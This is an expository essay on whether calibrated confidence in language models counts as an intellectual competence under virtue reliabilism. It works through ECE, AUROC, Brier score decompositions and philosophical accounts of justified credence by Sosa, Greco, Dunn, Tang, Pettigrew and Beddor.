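# Calibrated confidence in language models as an intellectual competence

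## Calibration, competence and the question between them

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Suppose a model is asked "What is the longest river in France?" and answers "the Loire" with 70% confidence. The answer is correct, but it is harder to say whether the 70% is an achievement of the model. The model may have some ability to judge how reliable its answers about French rivers are, or it may write "70%" after every answer, and nobody could tell which from this one question.

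Virtue reliabilism, whose chief defenders are Ernest Sosa and John Greco, distinguishes being right from being right through ability. It holds that intellectual virtues are reliable abilities to get things right, which Sosa calls competences, and that knowledge is success through these abilities. Calibrated confidence in a language model might be a competence in this sense, or it might be only a statistical property of the probabilities the model outputs.

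*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, users can tell from its low confidence when an answer is likely to be wrong, whereas the other model's wrong answers look just like its right ones.

### Where the confidence comes from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "the" gets 0.8 and "Loire" gets 0.9 after it, the answer "the Loire" gets 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric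 mean of the token probabilities instead, which gives the same answer a score of about 0.85.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant. It usually includes preference tuning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that reward models score highly. Preference tuning tends to make calibration worse.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. Answer probability, the figure just described, is the probability that the output distribution gives to an answer. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the whole response is one token (A, B, C or D). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is harder to use for open questions, because a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and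 token probabilities do not show how to add these up. The paper uses semantic confidence instead, which involves sampling many responses to the question, having a second model reduce each one to a short answer, and taking the share that gives the most common answer. If seven of ten responses about the river give the Loire, two the Seine and one the Rhône, semantic confidence in the Loire is 70%. Verbal confidence is what the model states when asked how sure it is.

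The three kinds of confidence can disagree about the same answer, and researchers disagree about which is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that variously favoured verbal confidence, token probabilities (on less common questions) and agreement among sampled answers. It then shows that the best-calibrated kind can change with the measure used to compare them, even when the answers stay the same. So a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it includes the kind of confidence.

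### Measuring the match

Take a model that has answered 200 quiz questions, with its answers grouped by confidence. The figures are invented for the arithmetic.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size. Here it is (40 × 5 + 100 × 10 + 60 × 5) / 200, or 7.5 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model is underconfident at 50%, where its point is slightly above the diagonal, and overconfident at 70% and 90%, where its points are below it.

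ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, which is a known weakness. If all 200 answers are in one group, the average confidence is 72% and 66.5% of the answers are right, so the ECE falls to 5.5 points although the model has not changed. This happens because the underconfident answers now cancel some of the overconfident ones.

A model that put 66.5% on every one of these answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the mistakes. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact values, and this model would have none. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores about 0.64, while the constant model would score 0.5, which is no better than chance.

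Proper scoring rules deal with this better. A scoring rule grades each probability against what happened, and it is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability it actually holds. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Say a forecaster holds that an answer is 70% likely to be right and reports some number *r*. Its expected penalty is

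0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)².

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.21, when *r* is exactly 0.7. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30. If the penalty is the distance itself instead of its square, the expected penalty becomes 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which is lowest at *r* = 1. That rule is improper because a forecaster who wanted a good grade would claim to be certain.

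The log score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. In the same example, an honest 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61 (in natural logarithms) and an inflated 0.9 has one of 0.76. The penalty for total confidence in a wrong answer is infinite. Base models learn by minimising this penalty on the next token, where it is called cross-entropy loss.

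On the 200 quiz answers, the model in the table has a Brier score of about 0.214 and the constant model about 0.223. Lower scores are better, so the miscalibrated model does better than the perfectly calibrated one. This is because its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. They describe their review as an illustration and not a full survey, but it means that evidence on calibration in current commercial models has to come mostly from outside the companies.

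The definition of propriety also assumes that there is a probability the forecaster "actually holds". For a person, this would be a credence, a mental state of believing something to a degree between 0 and 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe credences to models mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have them, though current evidence is inconclusive. They also worry that even if models have credences, the experiments meant to measure them may not be tracking them.

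### The archer and the outfielder

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, uses an archer to explain competence. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back, so that it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it would have missed without the second gust. Sosa treats belief as a shot at the truth, and knowledge in its basic form as apt belief, which is true because the believer was competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes a definition from his earlier work, in which a competence is a disposition with a basis in the agent that would make success at least highly likely in normal conditions.

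Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, starts from the idea that when people say someone knows something, they give that person credit for believing the truth. The person deserves this credit only if their own reliable abilities are an important part of why they believe it. In Greco's example, the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. leaps for a ball and catches it as he dives to the ground. In a second version, he trips and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. He catches the ball both times, but deserves credit only for the first catch. Greco also places the reliability in the knower, rather than in a process or method the knower might have hit upon by accident.

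Not every virtue epistemologist would accept abilities like these as virtues. Virtue responsibilists, such as Lorraine Code and Linda Zagzebski, reserve the word for character traits like open-mindedness, intellectual courage and carefulness. Reliabilists begin with faculties like eyesight and memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* observes that being fair-minded, unlike having good eyesight, makes someone a better person in an intellectual way. Zagzebski defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" (quoted in Brogaard's *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*), and her definition requires a motive as well as reliable success. A model would have to care about the truth to meet it, and very few people would want to base a case for machine competence on that.

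Reliabilism requires much less. Sosa allows that thermostats, bridges and hearts can perform well or badly. He writes that we even credit a puppet when its good performance comes from its own state and constitution, though he thinks calling it an agent would be a stretch. In an interview with Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, he said that aims can be functional rather than intentional, as when a perceptual system aims to represent its surroundings accurately.

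In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst judges that reliabilist virtues are the easiest to implement in machines and that Sosa's account of competence is the most promising starting point. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) similarly hold in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it can reliably track it. In *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, Van Eyghen (2025) argues that if intellectual virtue is a matter of behaviour, algorithms will probably exceed people in some virtues, such as unbiased perception.

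There are two reasons not to conclude yet that a calibrated language model has an intellectual competence. First, Brogaard argues that Sosa and Greco cannot keep motives out of their theories, and that these theories commit them to a substantial drive towards truth. She has some support in Greco, who requires that a known belief come from dispositions the person shows when trying to believe the truth. Second, Ohlhorst thinks language models aim at reproducing patterns of language and not at accuracy, so the most they can have is the practical virtue of writing plausible text. Models have become far more reliable since he wrote about early versions of ChatGPT and Bard, but his objection is about what they aim at, and greater reliability does not settle that.

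### Competence or statistic

The case for competence begins with what calibration requires of a model. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model can match its semantic confidence to its accuracy only if it implicitly "knows", before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. *Position* (2026) calls calibration a form of "introspective self-description", in which the model has to describe its own expected behaviour. If something inside the model registers these likelihoods and shapes its confidence, calibration looks a good deal like a disposition with a basis in the agent. On Nakkiran and colleagues' account, however, the model needs to grasp which answer it is likely to give but need not know which is correct.

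The opposing view is that calibration is a property only of a collection of answers, so a single answer given with 70% confidence is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A model can get a perfect calibration score by repeating one well-chosen number, as the constant model did above. Training also pushes a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, so a good match may show only that the training worked. On this view, it is a mistake to look for an ability behind the match, as it would be with a fair die that lands on six a sixth of the time.

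Both sides can agree that calibration is a statistic. An archer's hit rate is also a statistic, but the archer's skill explains it. The two sides disagree about whether anything in a model explains its calibration in the same way. Philosophical definitions can be applied to models fairly precisely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) did this for knowledge. They reviewed the standard definitions, worked out what these would mean for language models, and suggested evaluation protocols.

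Sosa and Greco built their accounts for people and their beliefs, so applying them to a model's confidence is an extension of their work. The extension is easier to judge one condition at a time:

1. Reliability. The model's confidence must succeed dependably at its aim. This needs some care, because a belief is true or false and a confidence of 70% is neither.
2. Origin. The match must arise in a way that could give a model an ability, and not from a trick like repeating the average.
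3. Stability. The ability must last through changes of question, wording and further training, or there must be a good account of why it seems to vanish.
4. Internal basis. Something in the model must carry the information about its own chances of being right, and the confidence must depend on it.
5. Aptness. The confidence must be accurate because of the competence, unlike the arrow that needed the second gust.
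6. Credit. The model's own ability must be an important part of the explanation, alongside whatever is due to the people who wrote its training text and the engineers who trained it.

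## What reliability means for degrees of confidence

Reliabilists usually measure a process's reliability by how many of the beliefs it produces are true. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) compares such a process to a vending machine, which is reliable if it tends to deliver what the customer selected. This measure doesn't apply to a confidence of 70%, because a degree of confidence is neither true nor false.

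Tang shows in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that we can't judge the reliability of credences by counting how many of the propositions they are about are true. Suppose people in a certain city know that it rains there on 90% of days, but they give rain a credence of only 0.51 every day for a month. If it rains every day that month, all their credences were in true propositions, so the process looks perfect even though 0.51 was far too low.

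*Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang, 2025) reconstructs Frank Ramsey's 1926 account of how to evaluate degrees of belief. Ramsey imagines someone who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A habit deserves praise when its degrees of belief are close to that proportion, and a single opinion deserves praise or blame according to the habit that produced it. This weakens the objection that a single answer given with 70% confidence can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Reliabilists likewise assess a process first and then judge its individual beliefs accordingly, since one true belief does not show that the process is reliable.

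Alvin Goldman, the best-known process reliabilist, considered a calibration account of reliability in 1986 and rejected it. He pointed out that if 70% of the propositions someone has opinions about are true, that person can become perfectly calibrated by giving each a credence of 0.7, and it seems absurd to call that perfect reliability. In 2010 he instead extended reliability to credences by replacing truth with closeness to the truth, though by 2012 he had some sympathy for calibration again.

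### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn gives two arguments against the proposal that a process is reliable when its credences have a low average Brier score. The proposal is natural because the Brier score measures how close credences are to the truth.

The first example compares a process that only issues credences of 0.6 with one that only issues credences of 0.9. The 0.6 process is at its best, meaning it beats every other constant credence, when exactly 60% of its propositions are true. Its average Brier score is then 0.24. The 0.9 process is at its best when 90% are true, and it then scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, so by this measure the 0.6 process at its best is always less reliable than the 0.9 process at its best. The 0.9 process also scores better if every proposition is true, with 0.01 against 0.16. Dunn thinks a measure of reliability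 should not have this bias, because someone who only forms beliefs like "it will be cloudy or over 70 degrees" conveys less than someone who believes "it will be cloudy", but can be just as reliable.

His second argument compares three processes for identifying birds. The first detects a blue patch in a tree and issues a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay. Few other things in trees are blue, so there is a jay 95% of the time. The second detects a red patch and issues a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal. Berries are red too, so there is a cardinal only 70% of the time. The third detects the same blue patches as the first but issues a credence of only 0.6. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0475, 0.21 and 0.17 respectively. The third process therefore scores better than the second, even though its credence is far too low for its evidence and the second's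 is exactly right.

Poor evidence need not leave someone with few justified credences, because a credence can be adjusted to the quality of the evidence. No credence would be better than 0.7 given a red patch, while 0.95 would be much better than 0.6 given a blue one. A defender of the Brier score could reply that red patches are poor evidence, and that someone with poor evidence has few justified credences. That reply would be fair for all-or-nothing beliefs, but it overlooks this adjustment. The argument does rest on a judgement about cases, but that judgement is hard to resist.

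A result from the literature on weather forecasting makes it clearer what has gone wrong. Take all the propositions to which a process gives credence *b*, and let *r* be the share of them that are true. Their average Brier score is

(*r* − *b*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term measures calibration. The second, called refinement, is smallest when the propositions in the group are nearly all true or nearly all false. For a process that issues several credences, each term is an average over the groups, weighted by group size.

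| Process | Credence | Share true | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Cardinal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Miscalibrated jay | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

The miscalibrated jay process scores better than the cardinal process only because blue patches are better evidence than red ones. Dunn argues that any scoring rule that rewards higher credence in truths has the same bias toward processes with better evidence, so he identifies reliability with the calibration term alone. All-or-nothing beliefs did not require a choice between truth and calibration, because a process that produces a larger share of true beliefs also comes closer to matching the full confidence of those beliefs.

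### Counting nearby cases

A good record can be luck. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks him a question, starting with the first. Jane often asks him questions and has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor. Everything he has told her is therefore true, but her method isn't reliable.

Dunn therefore measures calibration over a larger set of propositions: those to which the process assigned credences and those to which it would assign credences in nearby counterfactual situations. Dunn groups these propositions by credence, squares the difference between each group's credence and the share of its propositions that are true, and takes the weighted average of the squares, so a perfectly calibrated process scores zero.

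He admits that "nearby" is vague but gives some guidance. The surroundings vary while the process stays the same, so cases where Jane visits at other times count as nearby, but cases where she asks her classmates do not. Patterns that hold for a reason stay fixed, while accidental ones vary. The professor's alternation stays fixed because it is part of his character, but which visitors hear the truth can vary, since it could easily have been the odd-numbered ones.

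This gives Dunn a reply to Goldman. If it is only by chance that 70% of the propositions someone has opinions about are true, a uniform credence of 0.7 will stop matching that proportion as the person's opinions change, so it is not reliable. The reply does not cover someone who also has a credence in the negation of every proposition they consider. That person can give 0.5 to everything, and exactly half of those propositions will be true in every possible situation. Dunn accepts that this person is perfectly reliable but thinks they have a different problem, like someone who sees a tiger running towards him and concludes only that either there is a tiger or there is not.

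A medical example shows more clearly what the person lacks. A hundred patients each have a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. One diagnostic process uses only the swelling and gives each patient a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken. The other also uses the patient's level of pain. It gives 0.5 to the 50 patients with little pain, of whom 25 have a broken finger, and 0.9 to the 50 with a lot of pain, of whom 45 do. If these proportions are no accident, both processes are perfectly calibrated and so equally reliable. A doctor would still prefer the second. Dunn agrees that it is better, but attributes this to its refinement, a separate measure on which it scores 0.17 and the first process 0.21 (lower is better). He suggests that refinement may capture something like what Goldman called power, the capacity to answer many of the questions one wants answered.

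The Brier score of the quiz-answering model in the previous section's table splits in the same way. Its 0.214 consists of about 0.006 for calibration and 0.208 for refinement, while the model that always reported 66.5% scored 0 for calibration and 0.223 for refinement. On those 200 answers, the constant model is more reliable by Dunn's measure, but the quiz-answering model has the better refinement score. Refinement is close to discrimination but not identical. A model that gets 99% of easy questions right and always reports 99% has an excellent refinement score, about 0.01, but no discrimination.

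### Credences and their grounds

Tang thinks calibration is not enough for justification, because a forecaster who reports the long-run frequency of rain every day stays calibrated without looking at the sky. He thinks the earlier accounts go wrong by neglecting the evidence a credence is based on.

His own account uses an idea from William Alston. The ground of a belief is whatever part of the input the believer's mind actually takes into account in forming it, for example a visual experience or a memory. A credence of *x* in a proposition is justified, on Tang's account, if it meets two conditions:

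1. It is based on a ground, and the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that ground, is roughly *x*.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground that would make the probability clearly different from *x*.

He uses "objective probability" to mean a frequency over hypothetical cases, since actual cases can be too few. If the only coin in the world is tossed once, the actual frequency of heads is 0 or 1, but a credence of 0.5 in heads may still be justified.

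The second condition deals with ignored evidence. Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, illustrates the need for it with an urn of 100 numbered balls, half of them white and half black. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but forms a credence of 0.5 that it is white, based only on its number. Half the balls are white, so the credence matches the probability given the number. But given what the person saw, the probability is close to 1.

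Pettigrew thinks the second condition is too strict, though. Suppose a fair die has landed on 2 or 3. You learn exactly this, while I learn separately that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. We both have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on the die's being fair. Given everything either of us knows, the probability is 0.5. But if I knew only that the number is less than 4, the probability would be 1/3. Under Tang's second condition, your credence is therefore justified and mine is not, even though we have the same information.

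Pettigrew replaces the condition with a distinction between two kinds of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the probability given the ground the person used. It is propositionally justified if it matches the probability given the most inclusive ground the person has. The credence of 0.5 about ball 73 is doxastically but not propositionally justified.

### How the two accounts meet

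Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's theories pick out the same credences, although Dunn assesses processes and Tang assesses grounds. His argument draws on the generality problem, an old difficulty for reliabilism. Any belief is the output of many processes at once. If I see a red cloth on my desk and become confident that it is there, the process might be "trusting my eyes", "trusting my eyes in good light", or something narrower still. These processes differ in reliability, and a reliabilist needs a reason to pick one.

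Juan Comesaña's answer starts from the fact that two people can have the same evidence and the same belief, yet only one is justified because the other ignored the evidence and believed out of wishful thinking. Every theory of justification therefore needs some notion of what a belief is based on. Reliabilists can use that notion to pick out the relevant process, which is the one that produces a particular attitude to a particular proposition on a particular basis.

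Pettigrew applies this to credences. Consider the process that produces a credence of *x* in a proposition on ground *g*. It only ever issues one credence, so it is calibrated if the proposition is true in a share *x* of the nearby cases where the process operates. Those are the cases in which the person has ground *g*. The share of them in which the proposition is true is, near enough, the objective probability of the proposition given *g*. So Dunn's calibration condition on the process is Tang's condition on the ground. (This treats Dunn's account of reliability as a full account of justification, which goes further than he does.)

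Pettigrew's process concerns one particular proposition, which matters for factual questions because some propositions do not vary between nearby cases. The Loire is the longest river in France in all of them, so a credence of 0.7 in that proposition could never match the proportion of cases in which it is true. Tang discusses a similar problem, in which a student called Ida has a credence of 0.9 that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. He looks at the other things this teacher says about Darwin in which Ida has a credence of 0.9, and asks whether about 90% of them are true.

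We then have to decide which other credences belong in the comparison. Tang borrows Alston's answer that this depends on the psychological mechanism at work. If the mechanism responds to the teacher saying something about Darwin but not to the pitch of her voice, the comparison includes things she says in a high voice and excludes things Ida hears from her father. This answer assumes that each belief has a definite mechanism behind it, which Alston does not fully defend, and Tang does not claim to have solved the generality problem.

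### Why match a frequency at all?

Pettigrew thinks that even if these accounts correctly identify which credences are justified, they don't explain why anyone should want a justified credence. He calls this the Connection Problem. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who hold any credence at all in the proposition. Nobody thinks matching that proportion is valuable, so the value of matching the objective probability needs explaining.

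Pettigrew rejects the view that calibration is good in itself, partly because it is easy to achieve (giving 0.5 to every proposition and to its negation is enough) and partly because it can rank worse credences above better ones. If someone has credences only in a true proposition and its negation, then 0.99 in the proposition and 0.01 in its negation are nearly perfect but miscalibrated, while the useless credences of 0.5 in each are calibrated.

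His own answer starts from accuracy, on the assumption that a higher credence is better if the proposition is true and worse if it is false. A credence is then justified if no other credence in the same proposition has noticeably higher expected accuracy, calculated using the objective probability given the ground. If that probability is *p*, a credence of *x* has an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², which is smallest when *x* equals *p*. The earlier sum for 0.7 is one case of this formula. On any continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy, *p* is likewise the only credence with the highest expected accuracy. So people who care about accuracy have a reason to match the objective probability, whether or not calibration is valuable in itself.

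Dunn's reason for rejecting the Brier score doesn't apply to Pettigrew's comparisons. The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the ground, and Pettigrew compares credences that share a ground, so the term cancels. The most accurate credence available given a red patch is 0.7, whereas 0.6 is not the most accurate given a blue patch. Accuracy therefore gives the right verdict on the birds as long as nobody compares a jay credence with a cardinal credence.

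Ramsey had a more practical reason, and Tang fills in the details. People act on their degrees of belief, so if those degrees differ from the frequencies, the actions that look best will not turn out best in the long run. Suppose a user loses 1 unit of value by checking a model's answer and 4 by relying on a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time but reports 90% confidence, the user expects to lose an average of 0.4 by not checking, and so skips the check. The actual average loss is 1.2, which is more than the user would have lost by checking.

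### Adding Bayesian norms

Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), objects that all three accounts conflict with Bayesianism, because they let someone violate Bayesian norms and still have fully justified credences. Those norms require credences to obey the laws of probability, and require people to respond to new evidence by conditionalizing, which means adopting the credences they already had conditional on that evidence. In the case of ball 73, for example, a Bayesian who saw the white ball would move close to certainty, but on Pettigrew's account a credence of 0.5 based on the number is still doxastically justified.

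Bayesianism also has a gap, because someone can start out certain that the moon is made of green cheese, never change their mind, and still obey both norms perfectly. Beddor fills the gap with a reliabilist condition, which requires starting credences to be accurate enough on average across situations relevantly like the person's own. If a proposition is true in 75% of those situations, a credence of 0.75 has the best average accuracy, so the ideal is again to match the frequency.

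Beddor scores ways of updating by the same standard. Suppose it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and in 90% of those where someone looks out of the window and it appears to be raining. The most reliable response to that appearance is to raise one's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9, as conditionalizing would require. Beddor proves more generally that conditionalizing is the most reliable of the ways of updating that always give the same response to the same evidence. He assumes that people's starting credences are as reliable as possible, that their evidence is true, and that they know what evidence they have. His account needs no special clause like Tang's for ignored evidence, because a person who ignores evidence has failed to conditionalize.

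Since this measures reliability by average accuracy, Dunn's objection may apply again. Beddor answers it with the threshold, which he tentatively sets at the highest score the person can achieve on the topic. A credence of 0.7 about cardinals can pass if nothing better is possible. But Tang had already argued against tying justification to ability in this way. Someone who cannot follow a simple logical argument, and so gives its conclusion a low credence, may be doing their best without being justified. Beddor accepts that people with limited powers of reasoning can fall short of the ideal and still be justified. That may be a humane view of people, but it would be a poor standard for language models because, unlike Dunn's measure, it adjusts to ability, so a model too weak to avoid wild overconfidence would pass.

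### What a model's confidence could be based on

These philosophers disagree about why a credence should match a frequency and whether matching is enough, but in all their accounts the best credence on given evidence is the one that matches the frequency. That is a good reason to treat calibration as what reliability means for a graded output. Extending the accounts to language models leaves open whether models have credences at all.

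A low ECE on a benchmark is not enough for reliability. It is a track record, like Jane's with the professor, and reliability also depends on how the model would do on other questions of the same kind and on the same questions in other words. How far that range should extend is a problem Buijsman takes up for the outputs of machine learning algorithms. Dunn's guidance settles one part of it. Rewording a question changes the surroundings, but further training changes the process, so a retrained model's results are not evidence of how the original would do in nearby cases.

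The objective probabilities are also unknown. Clifton raises this objection to reliabilist accounts in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics* and offers a version that people could apply without knowing those probabilities. In this version, a credence is justified relative to a set of candidate methods and a measure of reliability if it comes from the method that does best on that measure. One measure is the average score on the data, which is also roughly what developers minimise when they train a base model. The probabilities of a well-trained model might then be justified relative to the alternatives its developers could have reached. This is much weaker than claiming that they match the objective probabilities, and it does not identify what any particular confidence is based on.

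The second shortfall is harder to fix because it is unclear what would count as a ground in a model. The exact text of the prompt is too narrow. If the model always gives the same answer to that text, the answer is either right every time or wrong every time, so no confidence between 0 and 1 could match. "Being asked a question" is too broad, since the only confidence that fits it is the model's overall success rate. Under Alston's rule, the ground would be whatever features of the input the model actually uses to compute its confidence. These might include the topic, how often the training text mentioned the river, or, for verbal confidence, the answer the model has just written. Researchers can change one feature at a time, in the prompt or in the model's internal state, and see whether the confidence changes, whereas the mechanism behind a person's belief is mostly a matter of conjecture.

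The distinction between the ground a person uses and the most inclusive ground a person has also applies to language models. A model's internal state might contain good information about which of its answers are wrong, while its stated confidence depends only on the topic. That confidence could be perfectly calibrated for each topic and still leave the information unused, as when the person saw that the ball was white but based their confidence on its number.

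## How a forecaster can be calibrated without being competent

A forecaster can use almost none of the available information and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and got 600 right. Someone who knows only this total gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Exactly 60% are right, so the calibration error is zero. Another forecaster reads the answers and gives 500 of them a 90% chance and the other 500 a 30% chance. Of the first 500, 450 are right, and of the other 500, 150 are, so her calibration error is also zero.

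The best argument for treating calibration as only a statistic is that someone who has never read an answer can match confidence to accuracy perfectly, just as an expert judge of answers can.

The Brier score, where lower is better, does distinguish the two forecasters. The base-rate forecaster, who always reports the average, scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The one who reads the answers scores 0.09 on the first 500 and 0.21 on the rest, averaging 0.15.

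### Sorting and labelling

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that show where this difference comes from. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives them easily by comparing three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts after recalibration, and the base rate. Recalibration here means replacing each confidence with the share of correct answers in its group.

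Take a third forecaster who sorts the answers into the same two groups but is overconfident, giving 100% to the first group and 50% to the second. Her Brier score is 0.175. Recalibration would change her numbers to 90% and 30%, which score 0.15, so miscalibration costs her 0.025. This is the calibration term. The base rate scores 0.24, so her sorting is worth 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. This is her resolution. The 0.24 itself is the base uncertainty, which depends only on how many answers are right. Together they give

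Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base uncertainty,

or 0.175 = 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.24. In general, let *c* be the confidence of a group, *w* its share of all the answers, *r* the share of its answers that are right, and *R* the share right overall. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*(*c* − *r*)² − Σ *w*(*r* − *R*)² + *R*(1 − *R*).

The last two terms together equal Dunn's refinement. Separating them matters because a forecaster can get a good refinement score just by answering easy questions. For example, the model that always reports 99% on easy questions has an excellent refinement score only because base uncertainty is low, and its resolution is zero.

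| Forecaster | Confidence, first 500 | Confidence, other 500 | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Reads the answers | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Reads them, overconfident | 100% | 50% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 | 0.81 |

AUROC measures discrimination directly. The forecaster who reads the answers gives 90% to 450 of the 600 right answers and 30% to 350 of the 400 wrong ones. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in about 66%, and the two tie in another 31%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81. The overconfident forecaster gets the same score because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

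Resolution doesn't measure whether the groups are ranked correctly. If someone gave 30% to the first 500 answers and 90% to the others, the resolution would still be 0.09, because the groups differ in accuracy, but the AUROC would drop to 0.19. A competent judge of answers has to form groups that differ in accuracy and rank them correctly.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a number. They argue that expertise lies in the sorting, and conclude that tests of experts should use the Brier score, not calibration alone. Anyone with the record of outcomes can correct the labels afterwards without knowing anything about the subject. But such corrections cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert note in a guide to checking weather forecasts.

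Real confidence scores from language models can look much like the base-rate forecaster's. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbal confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, which is close to semantic confidence. It tested small Qwen2.5 models, which got 28% of 842 questions right. Verbal confidence had the lower ECE after recalibration, at 3.7 points against 7.0, but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%.

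A forecaster can also discriminate well without considering the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a forecaster that bases its confidence on how hard each question is and ignores the model's answer. This forecaster had an ECE of 1 point and an AUROC of 0.83. They also tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most methods gave steady scores when the prompt or the wording of an answer changed, but their scores changed too little when the answer's meaning changed.

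Knowing which questions are hard is still an ability, and sometimes it is the one we want. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the confidence a model gives before reasoning from the confidence it gives afterwards. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the question. Once it has a particular answer to assess, a number that reflects only the question's difficulty leaves out that answer. The discrimination that a competence requires therefore depends on whether the confidence is about the chance of solving the question or about a particular answer.

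### Calibration without any knowledge

The base-rate forecaster has to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can become calibrated in the long run without knowing it.

Imagine a forecaster who announces a chance of rain each day and then sees whether it rained. A rainmaker controls the weather and wants to make the forecasts look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the rainmaker can predict every forecast. He makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 points from what happens. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) attributes to Oakes the general result that no fixed rule is calibrated on every possible sequence.

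Randomising removes the rainmaker's advantage, because he has to choose the weather before he knows which number the forecaster will draw. The clearest proof that this is enough comes from Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, and has two steps:

1. Suppose the rainmaker had to reveal his strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over enough days, it would rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for the other numbers. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use.
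2. With rounded forecasts and a fixed number of days, this is a finite game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that if a player in such a game has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, then the player also has one randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing the rainmaker's strategy.

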